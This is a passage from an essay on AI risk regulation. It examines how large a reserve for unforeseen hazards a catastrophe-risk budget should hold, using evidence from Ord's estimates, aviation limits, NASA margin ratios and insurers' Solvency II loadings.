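| Chance that the case is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The largest total is about 900 times the smallest. The formula shows clearly that the claimed figure is too low, but gives almost no indication of how much too low it is.

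Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is more likely to have made a tiny risk estimate too low than too high, because almost any other value is larger. This argument is stronger for an estimate of one in a billion than for the known-hazard estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the invented AI budget. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and 1 in 100 risk if there is one, the AI estimate rises only to 1.1 in 10,000. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems optimistic for an AI safety case, which rests on much less settled theory than particle physics. If the chance were 1 in 10, the total would be about 11 in 10,000.

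Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply is a problem for defenders of a reserve, because nobody can describe the mechanism of an unknown hazard either. They need a reason to think that approving an AI system brings more unforeseen danger than refusing it. The system's power and novelty are plausible reasons, and so is the discovery of several other ways it could cause a catastrophe. These reasons, none of which applies to a pencil, support a reserve above zero but don't show how large it should be.

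A developer can reduce the chance that a flaw defeats its safety case by offering independent arguments, because two such arguments are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. The LHC's safety analysis used three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes should still carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous charged ones on Earth. If that is wrong too, the long lives of very dense stars show that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. An AI developer who offered several independent arguments could fairly claim a smaller reserve, though not any particular percentage.

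### Ord's one in thirty

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, later estimated the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces the figures from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord gives about 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks of human origin, compared with 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total is 1 in 6, so unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of it. This matches the 20% in the invented budget but does not support it, because his estimate covers all technologies and not just AI. The 1 in 30 also works out at about 1 in 3,000 a year, more than three times the whole target of 1 in 10,000.

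Ord explained his reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. People living 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to name what now look like the greatest risks, and those who tried did not do very well. He gives nuclear winter as an example. Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, and people had often discussed whether they could end the world, but nobody worked out until 1982 and 1983 that smoke and dust might block enough sunlight to do it. The idea came partly from research on other planets.

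This is a reason for not going much lower than 1 in 30. Asked why the figure was not higher, Ord said he had "less ability to defend" it in that direction. One of the interviewers suggested that a century is fairly short, and Ord added that humanity might start managing such risks better. He also said that most of his 1 in 1,000 for climate change comes from mechanisms he does not know. His list therefore includes an allowance for the unknown in one of the named risks as well as in the line for unforeseen ones. Anyone copying the list into a risk budget would need to avoid counting that allowance twice.

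The Washington Legal Foundation objects that the odds of something totally unforeseen are "by definition unknowable" and that an expert in Ord's position should just say "I don't know". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* is much friendlier to the book but finds the 1 in 30 surprisingly high, at over thirty times the figure for nuclear war, though it does not argue for a different number. The post also questions Ord's remark that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which would put the 1 in 30 between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. The author thinks that even the order of magnitude may be in doubt for some of these risks.

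These criticisms seriously weaken 1 in 30 as an estimate, but they don't support using zero instead. If the risk from unforeseen hazards is unknowable, then nobody knows that it is smaller than T − K, and not knowing can't support an approval that requires it to be smaller.

Evidence can change the estimates for named risks. Ord reported in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the risk of the worst outcomes. It is hard to imagine a similar measurement for unforeseen risks.

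### Where one in a billion came from

A number can be useful without being an estimate of anything. The best example is the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure. Appendix A of the FAA guidance traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight-hour and roughly estimated that 10% of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit for all system failures together:

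1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000

Adding up the probability of every possible failure proved too laborious to be practical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 "failure conditions", or ways for its systems to fail, that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Nobody had counted the failure conditions, and the FAA describes the figure of one hundred as "theoretical". The starting accident rate is also open to dispute. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts accidents related to aircraft systems at four per 10 million hours and presents the objective of less than one as an improvement. The two accounts start from different accident rates but reach the same round number.

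Assuming 100 catastrophic failure conditions can leave room for failures that nobody has listed. A manufacturer who identifies 60, each exactly at its limit, uses 60% of the total and leaves 40%. One who identifies 100 leaves nothing, so the convention implicitly sets the reserve at zero at that point. One who identifies 150 could exceed the total while meeting every individual limit. A manufacturer could also gain room by splitting one failure condition into several, much as an AI developer could shrink a reserve that depends on the length of its hazard list.

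The limit has lasted because regulators never relied on it alone. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and they don't accept a calculated risk below one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because the safety achieved in service, with fail-safe design and qualitative judgment as well as the numbers, is still acceptable. It does not claim that 100 was correct. An AI regulator could similarly defend a 20% reserve as a workable figure that experience might later correct. But aircraft fly so many hours that a badly chosen limit has a good chance of showing up in the accident record, whereas a regulator would learn very little from years without an AI catastrophe.

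The argument against the implicit zero therefore succeeds against a rule that lets known hazards use up a target meant to cover all hazards. But it rules out only zero, and supports reserves of 1%, 20% and 60% equally. A regulator who wants to choose among them needs evidence or a convention that she can defend on other grounds. Even a reserve of one ten-thousandth of the target would avoid the implicit zero, though it would tighten the limit on known hazards only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001.

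## Can the record of other technologies supply the number?

To find evidence for a particular reserve, a regulator could look at the accident records of older technologies. In the most developed attempt to do this, Benjamin and colleagues compared the risk that analysts could have calculated for new spacecraft, rockets and nuclear reactors with the higher risk that accidents later revealed. They used the difference to draw up guidelines for how much of a safety limit NASA should hold back for unknown and underappreciated hazards. If the guidelines applied to AI, a 20% reserve would be far too small.

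NASA estimates the danger of a new spacecraft by probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. The method works well for accidents that start with the failure of several components, but badly when parts affect each other in ways nobody designed, as when foam from the shuttle's fuel tank punctured its wing. Tests of separate parts rarely reveal such interactions, and flying the whole vehicle often enough to demonstrate a low risk would cost too much.

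The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reports to NASA and Congress, warned in its annual report for 2014 that the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule might be significantly more dangerous than calculated, especially on early flights. The panel wanted "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the limit. Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how large that margin should be.

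### The shuttle in hindsight

Their main evidence comes from the space shuttle. A NASA team led by Teri Hamlin used the shuttle's most recent risk model, which included the lessons of both fatal accidents, to estimate how dangerous each earlier flight had been. For the first flight, the model gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. Benjamin then tried to remove what analysts had learned from the accidents. He replaced the figures for debris strikes and catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors with the lower values analysts used after the repairs, as a stand-in for what they would have believed before the accidents. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight to 1 in 42.

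Repeating this for later flights gave the paper's best-known result. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Before the 87th, the ratio was still about three. The figures for the first flight imply about 3.5, so the ratio depends somewhat on which flight one chooses.

The hindsight estimates are uncertain. If each flight really had a 1 in 12 chance of killing the crew, the shuttle had only a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. At 1 in 10, the chance would have been 8%. Either NASA was fairly lucky or the model somewhat overstates the early risk. The ratio may also be too low, because the model can include only hazards discovered by the time the team used it.

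The comparison also uses an analysis that nobody carried out. In 1982, the consultancy J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgment to estimate the risk of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. Compared with the hindsight figure of 1 in 12, Weatherwax's estimate was too low by a factor of about three, and Wiggins's by a factor of between 80 and 800. A fivefold margin would have more than covered Weatherwax's error but left Wiggins's estimate far too low.

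The shuttle's risk didn't fall steadily as engineers learned more. NASA had to stop using Freon, a chlorofluorocarbon, to apply the foam on the fuel tank. More debris then hit the shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer had also been unexpected. A regulator who planned to shrink a reserve as experience accumulated would need to be able to increase it again after a change like this.

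### Rockets and reactors

Rockets have failed often enough to provide statistics. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had launched at least five times by 1999. Their first five launches add up to 75, of which 21 failed, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches, the failure rate was about 7%, a quarter of the early rate.

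Some of that improvement came from progress on hazards engineers already knew about, which Benjamin and colleagues estimate typically halved the risk. Correcting for this would shrink their fourfold improvement to a factor of about two, which implies that unknown and underappreciated hazards initially posed about as much risk as the known ones. They made this correction themselves for other equipment. Early hydro-mechanical devices had failed up to 12 times as often as mature ones, and the correction lowered that factor to 6. For US Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles, it lowered the factor from 6 to 3.

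The ratio of total initial risk to known risk varied among the three rocket families studied. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, about three times for the American Atlas, and roughly equal to it for the American Delta. Delta's engineers had started from Thor, an earlier rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

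Most of these rockets had never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the researchers had to infer the "known" risk from the failure record. They apparently treated the slower decline of later years as the known part and the steep early decline as the rest. This quantity differs from the one in the shuttle study, because an early rocket might blow up from a fault its engineers had listed and assessed correctly but not yet managed to fix. Other researchers applied different statistical methods to the same records and got significantly higher and lower initial failure rates.

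Nuclear power offers the closest comparison with an AI risk budget, because an official study predicted an accident rate that we can compare with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that an American reactor would have a core-melt accident about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate, so Benjamin and colleagues put the true rate at 4 to 10 times the prediction.

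Three accidents is a small sample, and there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more even if the prediction had been right. The researchers also counted Fukushima as one accident because its three core melts had a single cause. Counting each melt separately would have raised the factor from 4 to between 6 and 7. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor, whereas the prediction was for American ones.

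The causes of the accidents are more informative than the rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known hazard. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem left out of the study's estimate of the chance that cooling water would fail to reach the core. Chernobyl began with harmful actions by operators, which the risk analyses of the time did not cover. So two of the three accidents came from something the analysis had left out, which is the closest the paper comes to a direct count of how often disasters have unlisted causes. But it is hard to tell whether nobody had thought of errors like those at Chernobyl or analysts just had no way to model them.

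### The margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues summarise their evidence as a margin ratio, the probability of loss from unknown and underappreciated hazards divided by the estimated probability of loss from known hazards. If the total risk is five times the known risk, the margin ratio is 4. They consider 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience, and suggest the following values.

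| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 cycles of operation, and its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | A new system with at most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, and no significantly new technology, new integration, scaling beyond existing knowledge or tight coupling | Delta, first 75 flights |
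| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, and new technology, new integration, scaling beyond existing knowledge or tight coupling | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and the same technical novelty or coupling, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if NASA had made its post-Columbia improvements beforehand |
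| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, and the same technical novelty or coupling | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with some support from reactors and studies of human error |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management, and new technology, new integration or scaling well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

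"Tight coupling" means a failure in one part of a system quickly spreads to others. The conditions come mostly from earlier research on accidents and are plausible. For example, one method for estimating human error multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people never have enough time.

The evidence for particular numbers is weaker than the table suggests. Most rows are based mainly on one programme, and one of those rows is based on a version of the shuttle that never flew. Time pressure, new technology and management style also tend to vary together across the programmes, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The guideline of about 1 in the Delta row doesn't quite match the data either. If Delta's total risk equalled its known risk, its margin ratio was 0, so the researchers seem to have set the guideline higher out of caution.

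A small difference in wording can also double the ratio. As the conditions are written, a hierarchical organisation with new technology gets a ratio of 2 if its time pressure is "moderate" and 4 if it is "significant". Benjamin and colleagues say the guidelines indicate typical magnitudes and recommend using other data where appropriate. In an earlier version of the paper, they accepted that nobody can evaluate these risks precisely, "since they are, after all, unknown or underappreciated".

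### From a ratio to a share of the budget

A margin ratio can be converted into a reserve. Let K be the known-hazard estimate, m the margin ratio and T the risk target. The risk from everything else is mK, so the total is K + mK, and the system meets its target if

K(1 + m) ≤ T, or K ≤ T / (1 + m)

The regulator must hold back the rest of the target:

reserve share = 1 − 1 / (1 + m) = m / (1 + m)

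If the unknown risk is 1, 4 or 9 times the known risk, the reserve must therefore be 50%, 80% or 90% of the limit. NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) gives an example of the same calculation. If the limit on the risk of losing a spacecraft is 1 in 100 and the total risk is five times the known risk, the known risk can be at most 1 in 500, a fifth of the limit.

The next table applies the formula to the invented AI budget, which has a target of 1 in 10,000 a year and four equal classes of hazard.

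| Margin ratio | Reserve | Limit for all known hazards | Limit for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

A 20% reserve assumes that hazards missing from the estimate add a quarter to the known risk. NASA's guidelines contain no ratio of unknown to known risk that low except zero, which is for mature systems. If the typical ratio of 4 held for AI, a system that barely passed with a 20% reserve would have a total risk of 1 in 2,500, four times the target. With a ratio of 9, it would be 1 in 1,250.

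The formula also answers the objection that an estimated reserve should not shrink just because the regulator tightens the target. If unknown risk rises and falls with known risk, a fixed percentage is the right way to express it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the two tend to move together because repairs after an accident often also protect against other hazards. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage. The photographs could also show damage from small meteoroids and orbital debris, which were already among the main known risks.

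They acknowledge that this fails when a repair addresses only one narrow sequence of events. Some AI safeguards are broad, such as cutting a model off from the internet during training, and others are narrow, such as a filter that blocks questions about a particular pathogen. Suppose a developer halves its known-hazard estimate with narrow filters. The formula would also halve the estimated risk from unlisted hazards, even though the filters did nothing about them. A regulator who used a margin ratio would need to check how the developer reduced K.

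### What NASA did with the margin

The effect of an 80% reserve depends on how the limit was chosen. In the 2014 handbook, NASA suggests setting an achievable limit by multiplying the shuttle's known risk by a factor for unknown and underappreciated hazards. In one example, a known risk of 0.02 and a factor of 2 give a limit of 0.04. Dividing the limit by the same factor brings the allowance for known hazards back to 0.02, so a new spacecraft doesn't have to do better on known hazards than the shuttle did. The margin makes the stated limit more realistic but doesn't make the design safer. The limit in the AI budget would instead be based on the risk society is willing to accept, so a larger reserve would force developers to reduce known risks or stop.

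NASA's margin is also only a best estimate. The agency sets cost and schedule reserves large enough to give 70% confidence that a project will stay within them, and its allowances for extra mass are meant to give even higher confidence. The 2014 handbook uses a best estimate for the probability of an accident because the uncertainty about unknown hazards, and the "arbitrariness" that comes with it, would make a high-confidence figure hard to justify. It describes its worked example as an illustration of a way of thinking, not an argument for particular values. This is a clear concession to critics of a numerical reserve, though NASA still thought the calculation worth making.

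The agency has kept the idea. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) calls any estimate based only on identified hazards "systematically non-conservative", meaning that it will tend to be too low. In its example, a complex mission with novel technology has a calculated 1 in 100 chance of losing its crew. Unlisted and underestimated hazards might add as much as four times that risk, for a total of 1 in 20. The handbook extends the principle to cost, schedule and security. Its example of a project's budget adds only 50% to the known risk, which corresponds to a reserve of one third.

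NASA's guidance uses the original ratios fairly loosely. One example describes a project that is under significant time pressure but puts safety first and has inclusive management. The original guidelines put such a project's total risk at about three times its known risk, but the example assumes five times. The guidance doesn't comment on the difference, so an AI regulator should not treat either figure as exact.

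*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) warns that risk analyses are "vulnerable to incompleteness", especially for systems still in development. It says that a calculated risk is not enough by itself to show that a mission is within its limits. The framework relies on an assurance case, which is like a safety case but also covers the mission's success. NASA lists this guidance beside the 2014 handbook on its system safety page, so the newer approach has not formally replaced the margin.

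It is unclear whether any NASA programme has subtracted such a margin when deciding if a spacecraft was safe enough to fly. The handbooks explain it with hypothetical missions. The safety panel's warning was about two real vehicles, but it doesn't show that anyone followed the panel's recommendation. This matters for AI because, if engineers have only described the margin in guidance, there is no evidence that it improves decisions or survives pressure from managers who want to launch.

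### Would the ratios hold for AI?

Benjamin and colleagues set a condition that AI cannot currently meet. Their ratios apply only if the known-hazard estimate is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating experience and full risk assessments. They rule out using the ratios with limited analyses that knowingly omit potentially important sources of risk. Most AI developers have no such estimate, and any who tried to produce one would have to rely on partial models and expert judgment. Multiplying that estimate by five would produce a figure that looks more precise than it is.

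This doesn't mean a smaller reserve would be enough. If an AI estimate omits hazards that people already recognise, the total risk probably exceeds the estimate by more than the ratios suggest, as with the shuttle estimate of 1982. But a developer who deliberately used pessimistic figures for the known hazards might need a smaller reserve. Without a standard way to calculate K, the same margin ratio could be much too small for one developer and too large for another.

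The shuttle data also provide little information about hazards nobody has identified, because both accidents came from known hazards that people had underappreciated. Benjamin and colleagues explain that tests and experience with earlier rockets had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight. The shuttle's factor of five therefore measures how badly people underestimated hazards they had already found. It is good evidence against trusting a developer's figure for a known hazard such as cyberattack, but very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe from an unidentified one.

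A regulator could accept the NASA ratio and still set a 20% reserve for unknown hazards. Suppose the margin ratio is 4 and unknown hazards account for a quarter of the extra risk. For every 1 unit of known risk, there would be 3 units from underestimated hazards and 1 from unknown ones, so a reserve of one fifth, or 20%, would be right for unknown hazards. But the regulator would also need to set aside 60% of the target for underestimates, leaving the same 20% as before for the known-hazard estimate. The quarter is invented, and a measured figure can't be derived from the NASA data.

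Another difficulty is that the ratios describe systems that fly repeatedly. Across the vehicles in the study, total risk halved after about 40 flights because engineers removed each hazard after it caused a failure. A rocket design can become reliable even after ten explosions. An AI developer can learn this way from small incidents, but a regulator who sets a limit on catastrophes is trying to prevent the failures that would supply the data.

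It is also unclear what would count as a flight. A model may answer millions of questions in a day, which looks like plenty of experience, but the next model may have abilities the first lacked. If each major release is treated as a new vehicle, no AI system gets near the 125 cycles needed for a ratio of 0, but if each conversation is a flight, every model passes that mark within minutes of release. The choice would move the reserve from 80% or more to nothing, and the spaceflight record provides no basis for making it.

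The ratios also come from much larger probabilities. The known risk for the early Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about 7%, so the total risk could be at most about 14 times as high before reaching 100%. With a known-hazard estimate of 1 in 50,000, the total could be up to 50,000 times as high. Ord and colleagues showed with their formula for flawed safety arguments that a small chance of a serious mistake can easily outweigh a tiny calculated risk. A ratio of 9 may therefore be high for a rocket but far below the maximum for AI. The reactor data involve probabilities closer to 1 in 50,000, but consist of only three accidents.

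Two members of the NASA team later tried a method that needs no margin ratio. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, begin with what experts believe about a system's total chance of failure from any cause. They then work out how much of it the listed causes leave unexplained. If P is the believed total, K the known part and U the unknown part, and the two parts are independent, then

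U = (P − K) / (1 − K)

If the experts put the total risk at 30% and the known risk is 10%, U is about 22%. In the full version, each quantity is a range, and the experts revise their belief about the total after seeing the analysis.

This works for rockets because people know roughly how reliable they get. The best have levelled off at about one failure in 200 launches, so engineers can reasonably doubt a claim that a new one will fail less than once in 500. Everett and Dezfuli say that most engineered systems are "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", which gives experts some basis for a belief about even a new design. AI has no record of catastrophes to base such a belief on, and the formula's result depends almost entirely on the total risk a regulator assumes at the start. If the known-hazard estimate was 1 in 12,500 a year and she thought the total risk was 1 in 2,500, the formula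 would put the unknown risk at about 1 in 3,100. If she thought the total was 1 in 10,000, it would put the unknown risk at about 1 in 50,000.

The reactor accidents give a regulator grounds to suspect that an AI developer's list is incomplete, even if she could not say how likely a catastrophe is. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they reply that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes.

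### New technology, built in a hurry

Defenders of a reserve can accept most of these objections and still argue that the record is useful, because frontier AI fits the conditions for a high ratio rather well. Developers compete to release models quickly, and they make them more capable partly by scaling up existing designs, though they can't predict everything the larger model will do. This is close to what Benjamin and colleagues mean by scaling beyond the domain of knowledge. Many models are also connected to other software, where an error can spread before anyone notices. On this argument, AI belongs near the bottom of the table, with a ratio of 4 or more, and any difference between AI and rockets is a reason to go higher.

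The argument is persuasive about the direction but less so about the amount. Four families of vehicle cannot show that hurry and novelty multiply unknown risk by the same factor in software as in rocketry. Assessors would also have to judge how hierarchical a company is and whether it puts safety ahead of its schedule, and most companies would describe themselves as open and careful. A developer who rated itself at 1 would reserve half of its risk budget, leaving a limit of 1 in 20,000 for known hazards, while a critic who rated it at 9 would reserve 90%, leaving 1 in 100,000. A regulator using the guidelines would have to do the rating or assign it to someone independent.

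20% is harder to defend as an estimate. It requires AI assessors to miss or underestimate less risk than the NASA guidelines allow for any new system, even one built from familiar technology without much time pressure. The best precedent would be Delta, whose early record showed almost no extra risk. But Delta's engineers could learn from Thor's failures. AI developers have had smaller incidents to learn from, but no series of catastrophes that could show them what to fix.

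## How do insurers put a figure on events they have never seen?

Insurers also have to allow for disasters that are missing from their records, and in Europe the law requires them to put a figure on these. An insurer sets money aside for the claims it will have to pay on the policies it sells. Under Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers since 2016, this provision must equal the probability-weighted average of all possible future payments, including those for events unlike any in the insurer's records. According to *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2015), by a working party of Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, insurers had generally provided only for outcomes they could reasonably foresee.

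### Events not in data

The Solvency II directive does not mention a separate allowance for unseen events, so actuaries and supervisors inferred one from its definition of the average. In 2009, the committee of European insurance supervisors advised that a model fitted to past claims will project similar claims, and that insurers must use judgement to allow for events missing from the data. It also advised against treating this addition as a safety margin, because insurers hold separate capital against bad years. The provision should equal the true average. Insurers therefore intend their figure as an estimate, and an AI reserve is hardest to defend when it is read the same way. The working party found that professionals still disagreed about how to make the allowance, and even about whether to make one.

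Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in *Solvency II* (2014) that it expected insurers to allow for "events not in data" under the new regime. It preferred this name to "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being rare. For example, records that cover only recent years may contain few liability catastrophes because the period is short. The regulator added a rule that bears directly on the AI reserve: "Applying a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method."

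The rule allows percentages only if insurers explain them. The regulator did not prescribe a method, but an insurer cannot defend an assumption solely by calling it "industry standard" or by pointing out that bought-in software selects it by default. It has to show that the assumption suits its own risks. An insurer that drops unusual claims from its data as outliers must allow for them elsewhere, unless it has shown that nothing similar could happen again. One that buys an earthquake model should check that it has also accounted for the resulting tsunamis. Some firms complained that parts of this were too burdensome. The regulator replied that its expectations came directly from Solvency II and that it would apply them proportionately.

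A regulator who took the same approach to AI would reject both a budget with no reserve and one with an unexplained 20% reserve.

### Three ways to find the figure

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, suggested three methods in guidance from 2011, which the working party reprinted. One is to count how often new kinds of claim, such as asbestos or tainted blood products, have emerged over the past 30 or 40 years, and how much they cost. If three surprises in 30 years had each added 40% to that year's provision, the average would be 4% a year. Lloyd's warned that past surprises may be a poor guide to future ones. The spaceflight record has the same weakness as evidence about AI, but insurers have decades of surprises in their own business to draw on.

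An insurer can instead list current threats and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's gave the examples of nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, a meteor strike and a tsunami hitting Florida. It said that assigning realistic figures to such events was "almost impossible" and that no list could cover every possibility. In a risk budget, a threat that somebody has listed and priced belongs in the known-hazard estimate.

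Lloyd's preferred to estimate the cost of unseen events from the pattern of costs that insurers had already seen. It wanted this to replace the usual practice of choosing slightly more prudent assumptions throughout. Solvency II called for transparency, and nobody could tell how much of a generally prudent provision was for unseen events.

### Beyond the end of the data

An insurer's records may include ordinary years and fairly bad ones, but none of the worst. The truncated-distribution method treats these records as the lower part of a complete curve and calculates the average of the whole from the average of that part. Actuaries often assume a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the total cost follows a bell curve. The spread of the logarithms, σ, determines how far the lognormal curve extends toward high costs.

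Let p be the share of outcomes that the records cover, and let z be the point on a standard bell curve that has p of the area below it. Φ(x) is the area below any point x. If the whole lognormal curve has average m, the outcomes below the cut-off have an average of

m × Φ(z − σ) / p

The insurer knows this lower average and wants m, so it multiplies by p / Φ(z − σ). The uplift is therefore

p / Φ(z − σ) − 1

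If the records stop at the 99.5th percentile, a level that costs should exceed about once in 200 years, p is 0.995 and z is 2.576. With σ = 0.5, Φ(2.076) is 0.981, so the uplift is 0.995 / 0.981 − 1, or about 1.4%. With σ = 1, Φ(1.576) is 0.942 and the uplift is about 5.6%. An insurer that expected to pay $100 million based on its records would add $1.4 million in the first case and $5.6 million in the second. The uplift is larger when σ is 1 because the worst 0.5% of outcomes then account for 5.8% of the expected cost, compared with 1.9% when σ is 0.5.

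The cut-off matters as much as the spread. The table shows the uplift for records that reach different distances into the tail.

| Spread (σ) | Records reach 1 in 20 | Records reach 1 in 100 | Records reach 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 28% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 163% | 58% | 39% |

If an insurer's records stop at the 99.5th percentile, two curves can match them equally well and differ by any amount beyond that point, so the insurer's answer comes from the tail it assumes. Lloyd's admitted that the method was subjective and very sensitive to its assumptions. It suggested a cut-off of 1 in 200 for consistency with the rules on insurers' capital, a reason of convenience that doesn't show how much insurers can foresee.

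### How Lloyd's arrived at 3 to 5%

Lloyd's had not published an explicit formula, and insurers came to use two versions. *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions* (Krvavych, 2015) derives and tests both. One is the formula above, with σ calculated from the variability of the insurer's records. This σ is too low because the records lack the worst outcomes and so vary less than the true costs. The other version replaces the p in the numerator with 1.

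Suppose the standard deviation of the recorded costs is 30% of their average, and the records include nothing rarer than a 1-in-20 outcome. The first version gives an uplift of 4.2%, and Krvavych's correction raises it to 5.2%. The cruder version gives 9.7%, so an insurer that wrongly chose it could nearly double its allowance for unseen events. That version would add 5.3% even if costs never varied, because 1 / 0.95 is 1.053.

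Krvavych also objected that the lognormal curve does not suit every kind of insurance. Motor damage claims are less lopsided than it implies, and asbestos claims more so. His alternative builds an approximate curve from the costs' variability and lopsidedness, without choosing a named distribution. He calls it "distribution-free", though it still assumes that a single parameter determines the curve's shape. With variability of 30% and records that reach 1 in 20, it gives uplifts from 4.4% for the least lopsided costs in his table to 5.6% for the most. Moving the cut-off to 1 in 100 reduces these to between 1.0% and 1.2%. The choice of cut-off therefore changes the uplift more than fourfold, a much larger effect than that of the lopsidedness his method accounts for.

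The Lloyd's method developed in a less orderly way than its formula suggests. In the talk *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016), Jerome Kirk, who had worked on the guidance, recalled thinking in 2009 that insurers needed to do something, that the method should be simple and explainable, and that "Surely it can't be a big number". Indicative results from market data were 3 to 5%.

Those results are hard to reconcile with the suggested cut-off. For ordinary variability of 10 to 35%, a lognormal curve with a 1-in-200 cut-off gives an uplift below 0.75%. To justify 3% at a typical variability of 15%, an insurer would have to say that it can foresee only events up to 1 in 12, and to justify 5%, only up to 1 in 8. Kirk and Krvavych conclude that the original figures were sensible, which is true if insurers' records extend to about 1-in-20 events, where the lognormal formula gives 1.35 to 5.9%.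 They acknowledge that each insurer still has to justify its chosen cut-off, and suggest doing so by combining scenarios with expert judgement.

Lloyd's expected better methods to replace its first attempt, and it has kept revising its advice. Its *Reserving guidance* lists a 2025 edition of the guidance on Solvency II provisions, with editions from 2024 and November 2019 in the archive.

### Pricing an invented attack

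American terrorism insurers rely on hypothetical events because past losses were of little use after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury can later recover some or all of this money through surcharges on premiums.

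Since 2016, the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. One scenario put a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods that the dust would reach, and asked insurers to estimate losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers may assume that the cloud service returns within a week.

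Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant firms respond. More than 700 may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar private exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Total losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion.

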